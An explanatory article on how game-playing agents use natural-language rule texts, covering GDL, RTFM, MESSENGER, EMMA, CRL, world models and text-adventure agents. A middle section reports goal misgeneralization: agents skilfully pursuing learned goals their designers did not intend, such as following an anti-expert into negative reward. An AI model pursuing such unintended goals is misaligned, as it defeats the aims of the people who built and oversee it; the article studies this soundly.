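# How game-playing agents cope when the rules are described differently

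## What does it mean to play from a rule text, and where can it go wrong?

A game-playing agent is a computer program that chooses moves in a game. Many well-known agents play only one game. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion, could not play checkers because its programmers had built the rules and aim of chess into it. Other agents receive the rules only when play begins, like a person reading the leaflet in a new board game. Such a description of the game in ordinary language is the agent's *rule text*, or manual. It covers the pieces, the permitted moves and the *win condition*, which defines which final positions count as a win, and for whom.

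Unlike Deep Blue, an agent that depends on a rule text can play skilfully for the wrong result. Two kinds of change to the text can expose this failure. A *description shift* changes the wording, names, story or language but not the game. A *rule change* alters the game itself, sometimes through a single word, as when "wins" becomes "loses". A person who has understood the rules plays the same way after a description shift and differently after a rule change. Whether a program does the same depends a good deal on its design and on how it uses the text when choosing a move.

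### From text to move

A *policy* is the function, now usually a neural network, that maps an agent's input to an action. For an agent with a rule text, the policy can be written as π(a | o, z), the probability of action a given the observation o (such as the current board) and the rule text z. A chess program's policy is just π(a | o). A *language-conditioned agent* is one whose choice depends on both o and z.

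How much an agent needs the rule text depends on what it can learn by playing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) separates tasks in which language is part of the problem, such as an instruction that names the place to reach, from tasks in which language only helps. A note that some skulls roll and others bounce saves a player a few lives, but the player could learn the same thing from enough play. A win condition can belong to either group. An agent that plays one game many thousands of times and gets a point for each win can learn what counts as winning without the manual, but if the game is new and the agent sees no score until the end, it has to rely on the manual to know what to aim for.

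The agent gets from z to a in three steps. First it reads the text, turning it into a goal ("get three of my marks in a line") and some notion of the legal moves. Then it plans, looking for actions that lead from the present position to that goal. Finally, it carries out the move in whatever form the game accepts, such as a click or a grid reference. *Misreading* is a failure of the first step, in which the agent forms a wrong goal or wrong rules from the text. An agent can also plan badly for the right goal, or choose the right square but output the wrong coordinates, and the score will look the same in each case. Reading includes *grounding*, which is linking words in the text to the objects and events that the agent observes. For example, a program can't use "three in a row" until "row" is linked to particular cells.

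The split is an analytical tool and does not always match how real agents are built. Luketina and colleagues describe designs of both kinds. In some, a module learns to connect an instruction with a goal state and produces a reward from it, and a separate planner or learner tries to maximise that reward. In others, a single network takes in the instruction and the observation and outputs an action. This approach was common by 2019. Such agents have no separate component that represents the goal, so an observer can only infer it from how they play.

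### How such agents are built

*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error on a numerical reward. It is usually formalized as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, Σ γᵏrₖ₊₁. In a board game the reward may be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, so somebody has already translated the win condition into a number. During training the agent therefore gets the goal from both the reward and the text. The training procedure doesn't require the agent to use the text unless the win condition varies from one training game to the next and the text varies with it.

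The part of an agent that looks for moves is its *planner*, and for board games a common choice is *Monte Carlo tree search*. The program grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position by repeating four operations. It follows promising moves down the tree, adds a new position at the edge, plays the game out from there to the end (at random, in the simplest version), and passes the result back up, so that every position on the path updates its tally. To decide which move i to follow, many versions take the one with the highest value of

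wᵢ/nᵢ + c·√(ln Nᵢ / nᵢ)

where wᵢ is the number of wins in playouts through that move, nᵢ the number of playouts through it, Nᵢ the number through the position above it, and c a constant that sets how much effort goes to moves the search has hardly tried. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most playouts. In the basic procedure the win condition comes in at a single point, the scoring of finished playouts. Reverse the scoring, and the same search will find losing moves just as efficiently as it found winning ones.

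*General game playing* aims to build one program that can play many games from their descriptions. In 2005, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) announced a competition in which each program received a game's rules at run time, without the game's name. The rules were written in the *Game Description Language* (GDL), a logical notation. Strass (2026) writes out tic-tac-toe in GDL in a university lecture titled *Game Description Language*. A few words have a fixed meaning: "init" marks what holds at the start, "legal" the permitted moves, "next" what holds after a move, "terminal" the end of the game, and "goal" each player's payoff from 0 to 100. Player X gets 100 if there is a line of X's and none of O's, 50 if there is neither, and 0 if there is a line of O's and none of X's. A program deduces the legal moves, the next position and the payoffs from these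 rules, and can then run a tree search over them. An *inverse* or *misère rule*, under which the usual winning result loses, swaps the 100 and the 0.

Apart from the fixed keywords, the writer of a GDL description may choose any names. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, note that two descriptions with different symbols may represent the same game, as long as the dependencies between the symbols stay the same. A logical reasoner reaches the same conclusions whether a square on the board is called "cell" or "chair". Because GDL is interpreted by deduction, a correct reasoner cannot derive a wrong goal from a correct description. This makes GDL a useful standard of comparison for rules written in English, which offer no such guarantee.

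*Large language models* are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, usually with further training to follow instructions. To make one play, a researcher puts the rule text and the position into the prompt and asks for a move. The game may not have appeared in the model's training text. If it did, that text probably contained the usual rules and advice, which help only if the prompt describes the usual game. Świechowski and colleagues gave four models the GDL rules of 35 games and asked, among other things, for the position that follows from a given move. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced an entirely correct position in 95.6% of cases on average, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 83.6%, GPT-OSS 120B in 80.6% and Llama 3.3 70B in 31.3%. Performance fell as the number of moves to simulate grew, and the errors included rules that the models had made up. These are good results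 for three of the four models, none of which is among the strongest of late 2026. However, this task tests the rules for moving and not the payoff clauses, so a model could get every next position right and still play for the wrong result.

### Same game, different game

In this tic-tac-toe position, it is X's turn. X holds the first two cells of the top row, and O holds the left cell of the middle row and the right cell of the bottom row. The magic square beside the board will be used to describe the same game in a form that is harder to recognize.

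```
X  X  .        2  7  6
O  .  .        9  5  1
.  .  O        4  3  8
```

Taking the third cell of the top row immediately wins the game for X under the usual rule but loses it under the inverse rule, where X should play anywhere else.

Playing "anywhere else" does not save X against a perfect opponent. The middle and bottom rows each have two free cells, and whenever X takes one, O can take the other in the same row. O never completes a line this way, and X must eventually fill the top right corner. So an agent that reads the inverse rule correctly and an agent that misreads it may both lose from here, the misreader at once and the other two turns later. To tell them apart, one has to look at the move rather than the result. Inverse tic-tac-toe from an empty board is a draw with best play, like the ordinary game, and Plus' *Tic-tac-toe, the other way around!* (2014) gives the centre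 as the first player's opening move, which X did not play here.

Inverse games need their own analysis, because playing them well is not simply the reverse of ordinary play. *Misère Connect Four is Solved* (2024) reports that the second player wins inverse Connect Four if both sides play perfectly, and that with other board sizes and line lengths the outcome may be a win for either side or a draw. An agent may therefore read an inverse rule correctly and still play badly because the game is hard for its planner.

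Tic-tac-toe can be disguised as a number game. Two players take turns picking a number from 1 to 9, without repeats, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. This is the same game because every row, column and diagonal of the magic square adds up to 15, and no other three of its numbers do. In the position above, X holds 2 and 7, and O holds 9 and 8. X wins by taking 6, which makes 15. If making 15 loses instead, 6 is the only number X must avoid, while O loses by taking both 5 and 1 (9 + 5 + 1 = 15) or both 4 and 3 (8 + 4 + 3 = 15). A *disguised game* like this keeps all the moves and outcomes of the original but makes them harder to see. Most people spot two X's in a row at a glance but have to do sums to notice the threat in 2 and 7, so a player may do worse in the disguised version even if it reads the rules correctly.

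The example shows both demands on a good reader. The first is stability under a description shift. If z and z′ are two texts for the same game, then π(a | o, z′) should equal π(a | o, z). If z′ also renames the board and the moves, we need a translation f from cells to numbers, and the condition becomes π(f(a) | f(o), z′) = π(a | o, z). Strict equality is slightly too strong a requirement, since a position may have several equally good moves, and an agent that switches among them plays just as well.

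The other requirement is that the policy respond to a rule change. If z′ describes a game with different best moves from o, the policy should shift towards them. Not every position tests this. The centre is a sound opening move under the usual rule and the recommended one under the inverse rule, so the opening move alone can't show whether an agent is using the rule text. The position with two X's in the top row can, because the best move there depends on the rule.

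An agent that ignores its rule text plays the same way when the rules are reworded or translated, because its policy, π(a | o), does not depend on the text. It also takes the top right corner under the inverse rule and loses. Rewording the rules is therefore not enough to test whether an agent reads them. An agent can also fail by changing its play whenever the wording changes, and it would look responsive in tests that only change the rules. Experiments with inverse rules test for the first failure, and experiments with disguised games test for the second.

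### What strong planning cannot repair

It is tempting to think that a sufficiently strong player will get by with a shaky grasp of the rules. A little arithmetic shows when that is true. Let r be the chance that the agent reads the win condition correctly, w its win rate when it pursues the right goal, and v its win rate when it pursues the wrong one. Then

win rate = r·w + (1 − r)·v

In an invented example, a weak planner pursues any goal so clumsily that the goal's direction hardly matters, with w at 0.6 and v at 0.4. A strong planner nearly always achieves its goal, with w at 0.95 and v at 0.02.

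| Chance of a correct reading (r) | Weak planner wins | Strong planner wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 95% |
| 0.8 | 56% | 76.4% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 48.5% |
| 0 | 40% | 2% |

At r = 0.8 the stronger planner still wins much more often, but it fails to win 23.6 games in a hundred, and 19.6 of those are due to misreading. The two planners win equally often at r ≈ 0.52, and below that the stronger one wins less often. In the limiting case, a perfect planner pursues the exact opposite of the right goal whenever it misreads. Then w is 1 and v is 0, so the win rate is r, and more search cannot raise it.

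How low v falls depends on the mistake. A tic-tac-toe player who thinks only rows and columns count, not diagonals, would still win many games. Misreading inverse rules does more harm because the wrong goal is the opposite of the right one. The formula also treats r as fixed and independent of planning, which suits an agent with a separate planner. In a language model, the same network reads and plans, and a stronger model may well do both better. The table shows only the effect of better planning with r held fixed, so it doesn't imply that stronger models play worse under odd rules.

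*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) makes the same point about an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts where actions lead and one that predicts reward. If the reward model is systematically biased, improving the first model can do harm, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

### Goal misgeneralization, and how a rule text differs

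Ngo and colleagues were discussing *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the one its designers intended, and then competently pursues that goal in new situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) retells a simple case in which an agent is correctly rewarded throughout, if and only if it collects a coin. The agent instead learns to go to the end of the level, which in training was closely correlated with getting the coin.

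Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, apply the term when a system in a new situation still has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. The system need not represent a goal internally or desire anything. This makes the definition convenient for game-playing agents too, because one can speak of the goal of a network that has no separate reading step.

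Their main example is an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. In training, an expert bot visited them in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that took the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it, steering skilfully around obstacles but collecting repeated negative rewards, even though the rewards were among its observations. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. That is a failure of capability, and it was less harmful. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have brought a reward of 0 or 1, while following the anti-expert brought a large negative reward. In the win-rate formula, the same contrast is the gap between 40% and 2% at r = 0.

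Another of their cases comes closer to a rule text. They prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 and to ask the user for any unknown values. The prompt contained ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns. It also included an instruction to give the value once all variables were known. Yet for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model output "What's 6?" before answering. Its behaviour fitted a goal suggested by the examples (ask at least once, then answer) rather than the written instruction.

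An agent that misreads a rule text also plays skilfully toward the wrong goal, but the goal has a different source. The sphere-visiting agent learned its goal in training and carried it into a new setting, where it followed the anti-expert. A language-conditioned agent takes its goal from each new text, so it may pursue the right result in one game and the wrong one in the next without any change to its network. A clearer sentence may be enough to correct it, whereas the sphere-visiting agent would have needed different training.

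Language also creates a difficulty because wordings and goals do not match one to one. The same goal can be worded in many ways, which makes description shifts possible, and a short wording may fit several goals. For example, "The game ends when a player has three in a row" is true of tic-tac-toe under both the usual rule, where that player wins, and the inverse rule, where that player loses. An agent given only this sentence has to guess which rule applies, and the usual one is the natural guess. If that guess is wrong, the writer of the text is partly to blame, so a fair test of reading needs a text that states the goal unambiguously.

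The two kinds of failure can also coincide, because agents learn how to derive goals from texts. Suppose three in a row wins in every manual an agent sees during training. The goals "complete a line" and "do whatever the manual counts as winning" then earn the same reward, so training gives the agent no reason to prefer the second. The two goals conflict once the agent gets a manual in which three in a row loses.

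## How do agents trained by trial and error learn to connect rule text to goals?

An agent can ignore its manual if the goal never changes, so researchers who want it to read change both the game and its manual between episodes. The right move on a given screen then depends on what the manual says. In the hardest version, the agent starts with no link between any word and anything on the screen. It has to use the score alone to learn both how to play and what the words refer to.

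### Civilization II and RTFM

An early program of this kind played Civilization II, a strategy game about founding cities and conquering rivals. Its makers presented it in 2011, and *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, 2014) describes it in full. The program used the game's official manual, which has 2,083 sentences written for human players. At each step it simulated 500 continuations of the game, each 20 steps long. For each position, a neural network picked the manual sentence that seemed most relevant, labelled which of its words described an action and which a situation, and combined these with features of the game to estimate the value of each possible action. The program then used the scores at the end of the simulations to correct the sentence choices, word labels and value estimates together. In this way it could learn to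 connect the word "river" to map squares with rivers, which are good places for a city according to the manual.

Against the game's built-in opponent, the program won 65.4% of full games, while the best version without text won 31.5%. (The 2011 figures were higher because the game software crashed more often in games the program was losing.) In a shorter test, the program did better with a manual whose words had been shuffled than with no text, but worse than with the real manual, which suggests that not all of the gain came from reading. The manual only gives advice, though, and the researchers set the goal of a high score relative to the opponent's.

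*RTFM* (Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2019) moved part of the goal into a document that the agent must read. The game, whose name is short for Read to Fight Monsters, takes place on a small grid with two monsters and two weapons. The document lists which monsters belong to which team and which kinds of weapon beat which kinds of monster. In one example, the goal is to defeat the Order of the Forest, and the agent sees a fire goblin, a poison bat, a fanatical sword and an arcane hammer. To win, it must find that goblins belong to the Order of the Forest and that fanatical weapons beat fire monsters, then pick up the sword and attack the goblin. A win brings +1 and a loss −1. Teams and weaknesses change in every episode, and the test games share none of these assignments with the training games, so memorising them is not enough.

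The researchers' model, txt2π, won 83% of unseen games in the simplest version, where the monsters stand still. In the full version on a 10 × 10 grid it won 43%, and only after training on easier versions. Stripped-down variants got stuck at around 50% even in the simplest version. They often picked up a weapon at random and then attacked the right monster, so they had learned half of what the game requires.

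Reading in RTFM is easier than it looks because templates generate all the sentences and the grid is made of words. The goblin's cell contains the word "goblin", spelled exactly as in the document, so the agent never has to learn what "goblin" refers to.

### MESSENGER

*Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan, 2021) uses a game called MESSENGER, which also has a 10 × 10 grid but shows the agent arbitrary symbols instead of names. There are twelve kinds of entity, among them a plane, a dog, a mage and a ship, and each one in play has the role of *enemy*, *message* or *goal*. The agent has to fetch the message and bring it to the goal. Picking up the message earns 0.5 and delivering it earns another 1. Touching an enemy, or reaching the goal without the message, ends the game with a reward of −1. Entities may chase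 the agent, flee from it or stay put.

In MESSENGER, the manual has about one sentence per entity, such as "the plane fleeing from you has the classified report". Two games can look identical on screen and differ only in their manuals and rewards, so the agent cannot win consistently without the text. The manual never states the win condition. The agent learns from the reward that every game is won by carrying the message to the goal, and it needs the text to identify which entity has which role. MESSENGER therefore tests whether an agent can match entities to the roles in a goal it has already learned, and a good score is no evidence that the agent could follow an inverse rule.

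Crowd workers wrote the 5,316 descriptions by paraphrasing prompts. A description may call the plane a "jet", an "airliner" or a "flying machine", and the bird a "winged creature". Hanjie and colleagues left the spelling mistakes in, including "plan" for "plane". They kept 2,863 descriptions for training and divided the rest between validation and testing.

The games are also split, into 44 for training, 32 for validation and 32 for testing. An entity that is the message or the goal in a test game never had that role in training. For example, if the ship is the goal in a test game, it was only ever a message or an enemy in training. An agent that has memorized which role each entity usually has will therefore go to the wrong place.

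The designers also prevented agents from learning some words through statistics alone. If "mage" appears in the manual exactly when a certain symbol appears on screen, a program can match the two by counting, without playing. So some entities, such as the mage, the orb and the sword, appear in training only as a fixed trio. Each of the three words then occurs equally often with each of the three symbols, and the agent can learn which is which only by touching the entities and comparing the reward with the text.

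The game has three stages. In stage 1, three motionless entities stand two steps from the agent, which only has to touch the right one. In stage 2, the entities can move. Each training game has one that chases, one that flees and one that stays put, but test games may have any mixture. Stage 3 adds an enemy that looks just like the message and another that looks just like the goal, so the agent can tell each pair apart only by how they move. It also adds a sentence that describes nothing on the grid. Expert human players won 98%, 98% and 84% of games in the three stages, using a display that showed the first two letters of each entity's name.

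### How EMMA attaches a sentence to a symbol

Hanjie and colleagues built a model for this game called EMMA (Entity Mapper with Multi-modal Attention). It uses *attention*, a standard neural-network operation that compares a query with several keys and returns a weighted average of the values paired with those keys. EMMA computes a query from each symbol on the grid, and a key and a value from each sentence in the manual.

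The first step turns words into vectors. BERT, a language model already trained on general text, converts a sentence z into one vector tᵢ for each word or part of a word. BERT stays frozen, meaning that training on the game doesn't change it. EMMA then forms the sentence's key and value:

k_z = Σᵢ αᵢ (W_k tᵢ + b_k), with α = softmax(u_k·t₁, …, u_k·tₙ)

v_z = Σᵢ βᵢ (W_v tᵢ + b_v), with β = softmax(u_v·t₁, …, u_v·tₙ)

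Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The matrices W, the vectors u and the offsets b are learned. Key and value have separate weights α and β, so they can draw on different words of the same sentence. In the sentence about the plane, a trained EMMA would take its key mostly from "plane" and its value mostly from "report", which indicates the plane's role. Hanjie and colleagues observed this pattern, with u_k giving more weight to words that identify the entity and u_v to words that identify its role.

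Next, each entity e on the grid looks up its sentence. Its symbol has a learned query vector q_e, and with m sentences in the manual,

γ = softmax(q_e·k₁/√d, …, q_e·k_m/√d)

x_e = Σⱼ γⱼ vⱼ

where d is the length of the vectors, 256 in the experiments. Suppose the manual also describes a ferry and a researcher, and the plane symbol's scores are 4 for the plane sentence and 1 for each of the others (the numbers are invented). The weights come to about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, so x_e is nearly the value of the plane sentence. EMMA puts this vector on the grid in place of the plane symbol. The cell now holds something like "carries the message, runs away".

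Finally, the network stacks the last three grids, so that movement appears as changes between them. A few more layers turn the stack into probabilities for the five actions (up, down, left, right, stay). These layers only need to learn how to deal with a message, a goal and an enemy, so they can treat a plane that carries the message just like a dog that carries it.

Nobody tells EMMA that the plane symbol and the word "plane" belong together. Early in training the agent blunders into the plane and gets 0.5, and the learning algorithm adjusts every learned part of the network, including the plane's query, to make such moves more likely. In another game the plane is an enemy, and the same move costs 1 point. The symbol by itself doesn't predict the reward, but the symbol together with the right sentence does, and over many games the adjustments pull the query towards keys made from words like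 "plane" and "jet". (Plots of the trained weights γ show most of the weight on the matching sentence.)

### Misreading the manual and playing badly

EMMA won 85% of test games in stage 1, 85% in stage 2 and 10% in stage 3. A variant that Hanjie and colleagues call Oracle-Map is the same network, but it is given the correct pairing of sentences and entities instead of having to learn it. Oracle-Map won 97%, 87% and 80% in the same stages. So a network of this kind can play the game, and most of EMMA's failure in stage 3 comes from grounding, or matching sentences to entities.

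A possible reason is that the query in EMMA's formulas depends only on the symbol. In stage 3, the grid may contain two planes, one carrying the message and one an enemy. They share a symbol, so they get the same query and the same x_e, which blends the sentences about both. The later layers would have to match each sentence to its plane based on which plane flees and which chases, and they mostly failed to learn this.

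The networks without EMMA's attention failed differently. Hanjie and colleagues adapted txt2π, the RTFM model, to MESSENGER, where it won 98% of the training games in stage 1 and 94% in stage 2, but only 2.5% and 0.3% of the test games. In stage 1, an agent that walked to one of the three entities at random would win about a third of the time, and one that moved at random won 7.8%. Because txt2π scored below both, its result can't come from random behavior alone. It is what one would expect from an agent that walks to the entity that was right in training. Hanjie and colleagues attributed the result to overfitting to the roles seen in training.

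This is goal misgeneralization of the kind described earlier, even though the agent has the correct goal in writing. An entity's role could change between training games, but there were only 44 of them, so a network could win by recognizing each game from its symbols and manual and recalling which entity had which role. This shortcut fails when the roles are new. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (Nguyen and Lee, 2025) gives a simpler example of such a shortcut, the assumption that "a dog is always a goal".

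### A penalty on recognizing the dog

Peng, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Reinforcement Learning for Language-Conditioned Tasks*, attack the shortcut directly. Their method, CRL, also uses attention to compute a vector c for each entity e from its symbol and the text, and the policy sees only c. The new part is a penalty on the *mutual information* between the two,

I(e; c) = E[log p(e, c) / (p(e)·p(c))]

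which measures how much one could tell about the entity from c, or about c from the entity. Take a training set with only dogs and ships, equally common, and let c stand for the role the agent assigns. If it treats every dog as a goal and every ship as an enemy, the mutual information is one bit, because either fact gives away the other. If it treats each as a goal half of the time, as the manuals require, the mutual information is zero.

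The exact quantity is hard to compute, so CRL trains a small network q to guess c from the entity alone and uses it to estimate an upper bound:

(1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ [log q(cᵢ | eᵢ) − log q(cⱼ | eᵢ)]

The expression in brackets compares how well q predicts an entity's own vector with how well it predicts another entity's. If knowing the entity doesn't help, the two terms cancel on average and the penalty is zero. CRL adds this penalty to the usual reinforcement learning loss, along with a second penalty that is meant to remove irrelevant detail from the text from c.

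Peng and colleagues trained EMMA and CRL from scratch for 30 million steps each, without working up through the stages. On stage 2, EMMA won 96% of its training games but only 45% of its test games, while CRL won 98% and 76%. On stage 3 test games, EMMA won 10% and CRL 32%. When they removed both penalties from CRL, its performance fell to about the level of the earlier methods, so the gain comes from the penalties rather than the extra attention layers.

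If dogs are goals in every training game, an agent that reads the role in the manual and an agent that remembers it produce the same pairs of e and c, so both receive the same penalty. CRL can weaken a link that holds most of the time, but if the link always holds, the designers have to add training games that break it.

### Attention inside a world model

EMMA and CRL learn what words mean only from rewards, which are rare. A *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts the result of each action, gets feedback at every step because each prediction can be checked against what happens next. If the manual describes a fleeing plane, a model that has linked the description to the right symbol will predict the plane's next position better than one that has not.

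In *Learning to Model the World With Language*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2024) built Dynalang, an agent based on this idea. It takes in one image and one piece of text per time step. Its world model learns to predict both, and its policy is trained on futures the world model generates. Dynalang learned MESSENGER's stage 3 games better than EMMA did, but they measured performance on the training games and started each stage with the agent trained on the previous one.

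*Language-Guided World Models* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such a model copes with new games. Its benchmark, MESSENGER-WM, uses the stage 2 game and has three test settings. In NewCombo, three entities that never appeared together in training do so, each with a familiar role and movement. In NewAttr, the trio is familiar but each entity has a new role, a new movement or both. NewAll combines the two difficulties. For example, the mage never stands still in the training data, so a model that relies on that data over the manual will predict that the mage moves when it should stay still. A Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, predicted new games only slightly better than a model with no text. With EMMA's attention added, it came close to a model that received the correct interpretation of the manual.

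Nguyen and Lee's own system, LED-WM, followed in November 2025. It takes DreamerV3, the world model that Dynalang also builds on, and replaces the part that encodes observations. As in EMMA, each symbol supplies a query, each sentence a key and a value, and the result goes back into the symbol's cell. The main change is that the query also contains the entity's history of movement. At each step, LED-WM computes

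Dₜ = (pₜ − aₜ)/‖pₜ − aₜ‖ · (pₜ − pₜ₋₁)/‖pₜ − pₜ₋₁‖

where p is the entity's position and a the agent's. The first factor points from the agent to the entity and the second in the direction the entity has just moved, so D is 1 for an entity running straight away and −1 for one coming straight at the agent. Two planes that move differently now have different queries and can pick out different sentences, which EMMA's could not.

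The table below shows win rates, in percent, for LED-WM and the earlier agents. It is Nguyen and Lee's comparison, corrected with the original results of Hanjie and colleagues.

| Agent | Games | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA, trained stage by stage | training | 88 | 95 | 22 |
| EMMA, trained stage by stage | test | 85 | 85 | 10 |
| EMMA, trained from scratch | test | 85 | 45 | 10 |
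| CRL | test | 88 | 76 | 32 |
| Dynalang | test | about 3 | about 4 | about 3 |
| LED-WM | test | 100 | 51.6 | 35.0 |

Hanjie and colleagues report that EMMA won 10% of test games in stage 3 after training with a curriculum (stage by stage). Nguyen and Lee list that 10% as the result without a curriculum and 22% as the result with one. Their figures for EMMA with a curriculum, 88%, 95% and 22%, are actually the win rates that Hanjie and colleagues report for the *training* games. The gap between 22% and 10% therefore shows how much worse EMMA did on unfamiliar games, not the effect of the curriculum. The curriculum probably does matter in stage 2, where EMMA won 85% of test games with it and 45% without.

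The other correction is to the units of Dynalang's scores, which Nguyen and Lee print as 0.03, 0.04 and 0.03 in a table where the other rows are percentages. These are almost certainly fractions, or 3% to 4%. They tested agents on 1,000 episodes, so a single win is worth 0.1%, and no five agents could average 0.03% with the printed spread of 0.02. Either way, Dynalang fails on unseen games. Nguyen and Lee suspect this is because it has no built-in mechanism for pairing entities with sentences. They also trained it without the stage-by-stage curriculum that Lin and colleagues used, which may have contributed.

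On the corrected figures, LED-WM is the best of these agents in stage 1, roughly level with CRL in stage 3, and well behind both CRL and curriculum-trained EMMA in stage 2. Its trouble in stage 2 seems to be with how entities move, since it won 96.6% of games on an easier variant that keeps the training mixture of one chaser, one fleer and one motionless entity. Nguyen and Lee suggest CRL does better on the ordinary stage 2 because it counters shortcuts like the one about the dog. That can't be the whole explanation, because the easier variant also gives entities roles they did not have in training, and LED-WM handled those.

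On MESSENGER-WM, where a perfect game scores 1.5, LED-WM averaged 1.31 in NewCombo, 1.15 in NewAttr and 1.16 in NewAll. The best of the agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' world model scored 1.18, 0.96 and 0.62, even though they had expert demonstrations. All of these agents are small networks trained for one family of games, so their scores don't indicate how a large language model would do.

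### How much of the difficulty is the wording?

None of the win rates in the table measures the effect of a description shift alone. Nguyen and Lee list what is new in each test setting of MESSENGER and MESSENGER-WM, and every setting combines new synonyms and paraphrases with new trios of entities, new roles, new movements or several of these. We therefore can't tell from the win rates whether an agent lost because of the unfamiliar wording or the unfamiliar game.

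High scores are more informative than low ones here. LED-WM won every test game in stage 1 and 96.6% in the easier variant of stage 2, both with new wording, so the new wording can't have lowered its scores much. This applies to the kind of rewording in MESSENGER, where crowd workers described the same thing, such as a fleeing plane, in different ways. None of the manuals are set in a new story or written in another language.

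Hanjie and colleagues came closer to testing wording alone by altering EMMA's manuals on stage 2 test games. EMMA normally won 85% of these games, but it won 75% when the manuals gave the entities names it had not seen in training. The ten-point drop is a fair estimate of the effect of new words, although the replacement sentences also came from templates instead of crowd workers. A rival method that matched words to symbols by counting fell from 41% to 8.5%, because it had no counts for the new words. EMMA's win rate probably fell less because of BERT, which had already learned from general text that an "airliner" is much like a "plane".

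Adding a sentence about an entity not in the game did little harm, with EMMA still winning 78% of games. Deleting a sentence at random cut its win rate to 33%. A person could have worked out the missing role by elimination, because there are three entities and three roles. This is hard for EMMA because its weights γ always add up to 1, so an entity without its own sentence receives a blend of the sentences about the others.

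Negation also caused trouble. In a separate experiment, Hanjie and colleagues trained EMMA with manuals of which a quarter contained a negated sentence, such as "the mage is not the message" in place of "the mage is an enemy". Together with the other two sentences, this still determines every role, so it is a true description shift. On stage 2 test games with the same share of negated manuals, EMMA won 59% on average, with a standard deviation of 33 points over three training runs. Three quarters of those manuals contained no negation, so misreading the negated sentences could not by itself have lowered the average that far from 85%. More likely, the negations kept some runs from learning which sentence belonged to which symbol.

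## Do trained agents read the text at all, and what happens when it is reworded?

An agent trained on a narrow set of texts can ignore the words, as txt2π probably did when it went to whichever entity had been right in training. It can also depend on the exact wording, so that a synonym makes it play worse. Researchers have studied both faults in text adventures, computer games in which the player reads a description of the surroundings and answers with a short command such as "move rug". These games have no manual. The words are in the observation o and the actions a, and the agent learns its goal from the score. The experiments therefore show how training affects an agent's reading in general, but give only indirect evidence of how it would treat a written win condition.

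### Text adventures in code

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2015) introduced DRRN (deep reinforcement relevance network), an agent for such games. One neural network turns the description o into a vector, and another does the same for each available command a. DRRN uses the two vectors to compute Q(o, a), an estimate of the total reward that will follow if it chooses a. It is more likely to choose commands with higher estimates.

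Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, tested how much a later version of DRRN relied on the meaning of the words. They replaced its text-reading networks with a function that turns each text into an integer, called a *hash code*, and uses that integer as the seed for a random vector. The same text always gets the same vector, but two descriptions that differ by one word get unrelated vectors. A person playing this way would see "0x6fc" instead of a description of the living room, and would have to choose between commands like "0x3a04" and "0x16bb".

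Both versions trained on 12 games, with three runs of 100,000 steps per game. The hash agent ended with a higher score than DRRN in five games, the same score in six, and a lower one only in Zork I (35.5 against 39.4, out of 350 points). On average it earned 25% of the available points, and DRRN earned 21%. Nearly all of that lead comes from Pentari, where the hash agent scored 51.9 out of 70 and DRRN scored 26.5. Without Pentari the two score about the same, which is still surprising because the hash agent cannot read.

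In another variant, Yao and colleagues cut each description down to the location's name and left the commands in English, and the average fell to 12%. This agent still had meaningful words, but it could no longer tell the living room with the rug in place from the living room with the trap door showing. The hash agent could tell them apart without knowing what a rug is, which helps explain the result. Because it was trained and scored on the same game, it could memorize which command had worked in which situation. The game also listed the valid commands at every step, so the agent had little to memorize.

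Memorized values don't help in a different game. Yao and colleagues took text-reading networks trained on Zork I, froze them, and trained the rest of the agent on Zork III for 10,000 steps. The hash agent reached about 0.3 out of 7 points and ordinary DRRN scored even lower, so what it had learned about the words of Zork I was too specific to carry over. A version also trained to work out which command came between two successive descriptions reached about 1 point. Agents trained from scratch on Zork III for ten times as long got about 0.4.

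In a more encouraging follow-up, *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games*, Gu, Yao and colleagues (2022) kept DRRN's text-reading networks and added a hash code for the agent's wider situation, including the latest description of every location it had visited. On six games, this combination earned an average of 36% of the points, against 28% for plain DRRN. When they removed the text-reading networks and left only the code, the average dropped to 21%, and the score in Zork I fell from 51.2 to 4.13. A code based on the game's true internal state did hardly better (22%), so the drop was not due to a faulty summary of the situation.

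This seems to contradict the earlier result, in which the original hash agent earned 34% on the same six games. Gu and colleagues point to a difference in how the two agents used the codes. The original agent had separate codes for the latest message, the player's inventory and the location. Two situations with the same inventory therefore shared part of their representation, and what the agent learned in one carried over a little to the other. When one code covers the whole situation, even opening a window produces a code the agent has never seen.

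The 2022 experiment shows that an agent needs some way to treat similar situations alike, and that reading the text is a good way to do this. But three meaningless codes side by side did nearly as well as the full system, so the agent may not need the meanings of words.

### Rewording the commands

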